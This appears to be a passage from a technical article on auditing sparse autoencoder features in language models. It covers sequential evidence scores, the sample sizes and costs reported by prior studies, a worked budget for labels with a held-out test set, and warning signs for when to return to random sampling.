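Suppose the auditor wants to show that amplifying the dosing feature has the intended effect on at least 80% of prompts, and the observed share stays at 95%. With this sequence, they can stop after about 350 interventions. The same kind of interval with a fixed sample size would need 82.

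For rare failures, this version is hopeless. It would take about 139,000 inputs without a failure to get the upper bound below 1%, because the formula allows for the widest possible variation in the results, and rare failures vary much less. An auditor can do far better by keeping a running score of the evidence against a failure rate of 1% or more:

evidence = (0.999 ÷ 0.99)^successes × (0.001 ÷ 0.01)^failures

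The score is the probability of the results under a failure rate of 0.1%, divided by their probability under a rate of 1%. It starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 1.009, and each failure divides it by 10. If the true rate is 1% or more, the score doesn't grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the score after every input and claim a rate under 1% as soon as the score reaches 20.

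With a comparison rate of 0.1% and no failures, this test takes 332 inputs instead of 299. Each failure adds about 255 more inputs but doesn't end the test. The auditor must choose the comparison rate before starting. If a feature's true rate is 0.5%, the score usually fails to reach 20 with a comparison rate of 0.1%, but reaches it after about 1,940 inputs on average with a comparison rate of 0.5%. For a joint claim about 1,000 features, each score has to reach 20,000, which takes 1,095 inputs with a comparison rate of 0.1% and no failures.

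The company may also want to keep monitoring the features after the audit. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) studies how to combine evidence from many streams of data into one test and how long such tests take on average to raise an alarm.

### What recent studies spend on each feature

Most studies of features use far fewer test inputs than these claims require. Tian and colleagues generate ten texts per feature. If all ten activate it, the failure rate on such texts could still be as high as 26%. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando use twelve texts that should activate the feature in each evaluation, which lowers that bound to 22%. These budgets can be sensible for comparing averages across thousands of features, but they are too small to certify an individual feature.

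The dollar costs are also small. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 features, with $5 spent on writing explanations and $45 on scoring them.

| Study | Work per feature | Reported cost per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, single explanation | One language model call | $0.0002 |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, with four revisions | 13 calls, about 17,000 tokens | $0.006 |
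| *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* | An explanation from 40 examples, plus automated scoring | $0.09 |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | 180 images with three human ratings each | $2.16 |
| Liu and colleagues, DAFI | Up to ten rounds on inputs and outputs | 758,000 tokens |
| Liu and colleagues, Claude Code without a limit | 194 turns on average | 13.3 million tokens |

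Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured their costs with GPT-4o mini and project about $0.12 per feature for a frontier model, which is probably too low. The same projection method gives $0.002 for GPT-4o mini, about a third of the $0.006 they measured. Correcting by the same factor would raise the frontier estimate to about $0.40.

The extra spending on Claude Code brought little improvement on the input side. Without a limit, Claude Code scored 94.0% on only 25 features, compared with 91.4% for DAFI.

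At the rates that Oikarinen and colleagues paid, three ratings of an image cost $0.012. The two-stage plan would cost $1,320, the uniform plan $3,600, and the joint claim roughly $11,800. However, the workers' error rate of 23% would mask a failure rate of 1%, so an auditor making claims about rates that low needs more careful and more expensive raters.

The number of features also affects which way of collecting evidence uses fewer input tokens. For one feature, DAFI's vocabulary templates use 87% fewer than running a large collection of texts through the model. For 100 features they use 86% more, because a single pass through the collection covers every feature, while follow-up tests have to be run separately for each one. These figures imply that the two methods use the same number of tokens at about 50 features.

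Another option is to train a general tool once and reuse it across audits. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. Training took 10 GPU hours for a model with eight billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion. The trained models did well at uncovering information hidden in fine-tuned models, but adding SAE features to the training tasks gave mixed results. An auditor might use such a tool to suggest explanations, but would still need to budget queries for testing them.

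### A budget template

Suppose the company in the dosing example now agrees to pay for 600 labels, and wants to claim that the feature misses under 1% of the dosing questions filed under "medicines" in the app. The auditor could divide the labels like this:

| Part | Labels | Purpose | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 50 | Check the language model's labels against a careful rater | The language model is wrong on under 6% of messages |
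| Adaptive phase | 115 | Search for missed questions and learn what they have in common | No bound |
| Random holdout | 335 | Test about 300 dosing questions from the "medicines" topic | The feature misses under 1% of them |
| Reserve for shift | 100 | Test dosing questions in forwarded pharmacy emails | The feature misses under 3% of them |

The strength of the claim determines the size of the holdout, and the auditor can adjust the rest of the budget. If the company mainly wants to find and fix failures, the adaptive phase should get most of the labels, and the company will have to accept a weaker claim.

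The auditor should draw the holdout first, label it last, and keep it out of the acquisition rule's inputs and hidden from anyone revising the explanation. In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, the agents also can't see the texts used to score them. If the company changes the feature or the cutoff after seeing the holdout results, the auditor needs a new holdout.

If one of 300 dosing questions in the holdout leaves the feature off, the auditor should report an upper bound of 1.6% on the miss rate. They shouldn't keep adding labels until the bound drops below 1%, unless they planned from the start to use the running evidence score.

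A holdout of this size can also miss whole kinds of message. If there were 100 equally common kinds, a random sample of 300 messages would miss about five of them. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (2026) bounds how common a category can be if it never appeared in the sample. The reserve is for kinds the auditor already expects to be rare or absent.

### When to go back to random sampling

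A speedup factor close to 1 in the pilot is the first warning sign, but even a real saving may not be worth the effort. The largest saving Liu and colleagues found in their tests of whole models was 28%, or 56 of 200 labels. At $0.012 per label, that saves 67 cents, which won't cover the cost of setting up a surrogate. If a pharmacist charges $5 per label, avoiding the same 56 labels saves $280.

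During the adaptive phase, the auditor should compare the surrogate's predictions with each batch of labels. If the surrogate predicts that 20% of a batch of 50 messages are dosing questions, the labels should show about ten. If the surrogate is correct, the chance of finding one or none is about 0.02%, so that result means the surrogate is wrong about this kind of message. The auditor can retrain it once and try another batch. If the predictions are still far off, the auditor should use the remaining labels on a random sample.

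Extreme weights are the third warning sign. If 199 labels have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 100, the 200 labels have an effective sample size of about four. The auditor can raise the minimum sampling probability before the phase begins, but shouldn't trim the weight after seeing the label.

Random sampling may be hard to beat even when nothing goes wrong. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of estimates that combine model predictions with selected labels. According to that analysis, uniform sampling may be competitive when the auditor also wants intervals that stay valid when the results are checked continuously.
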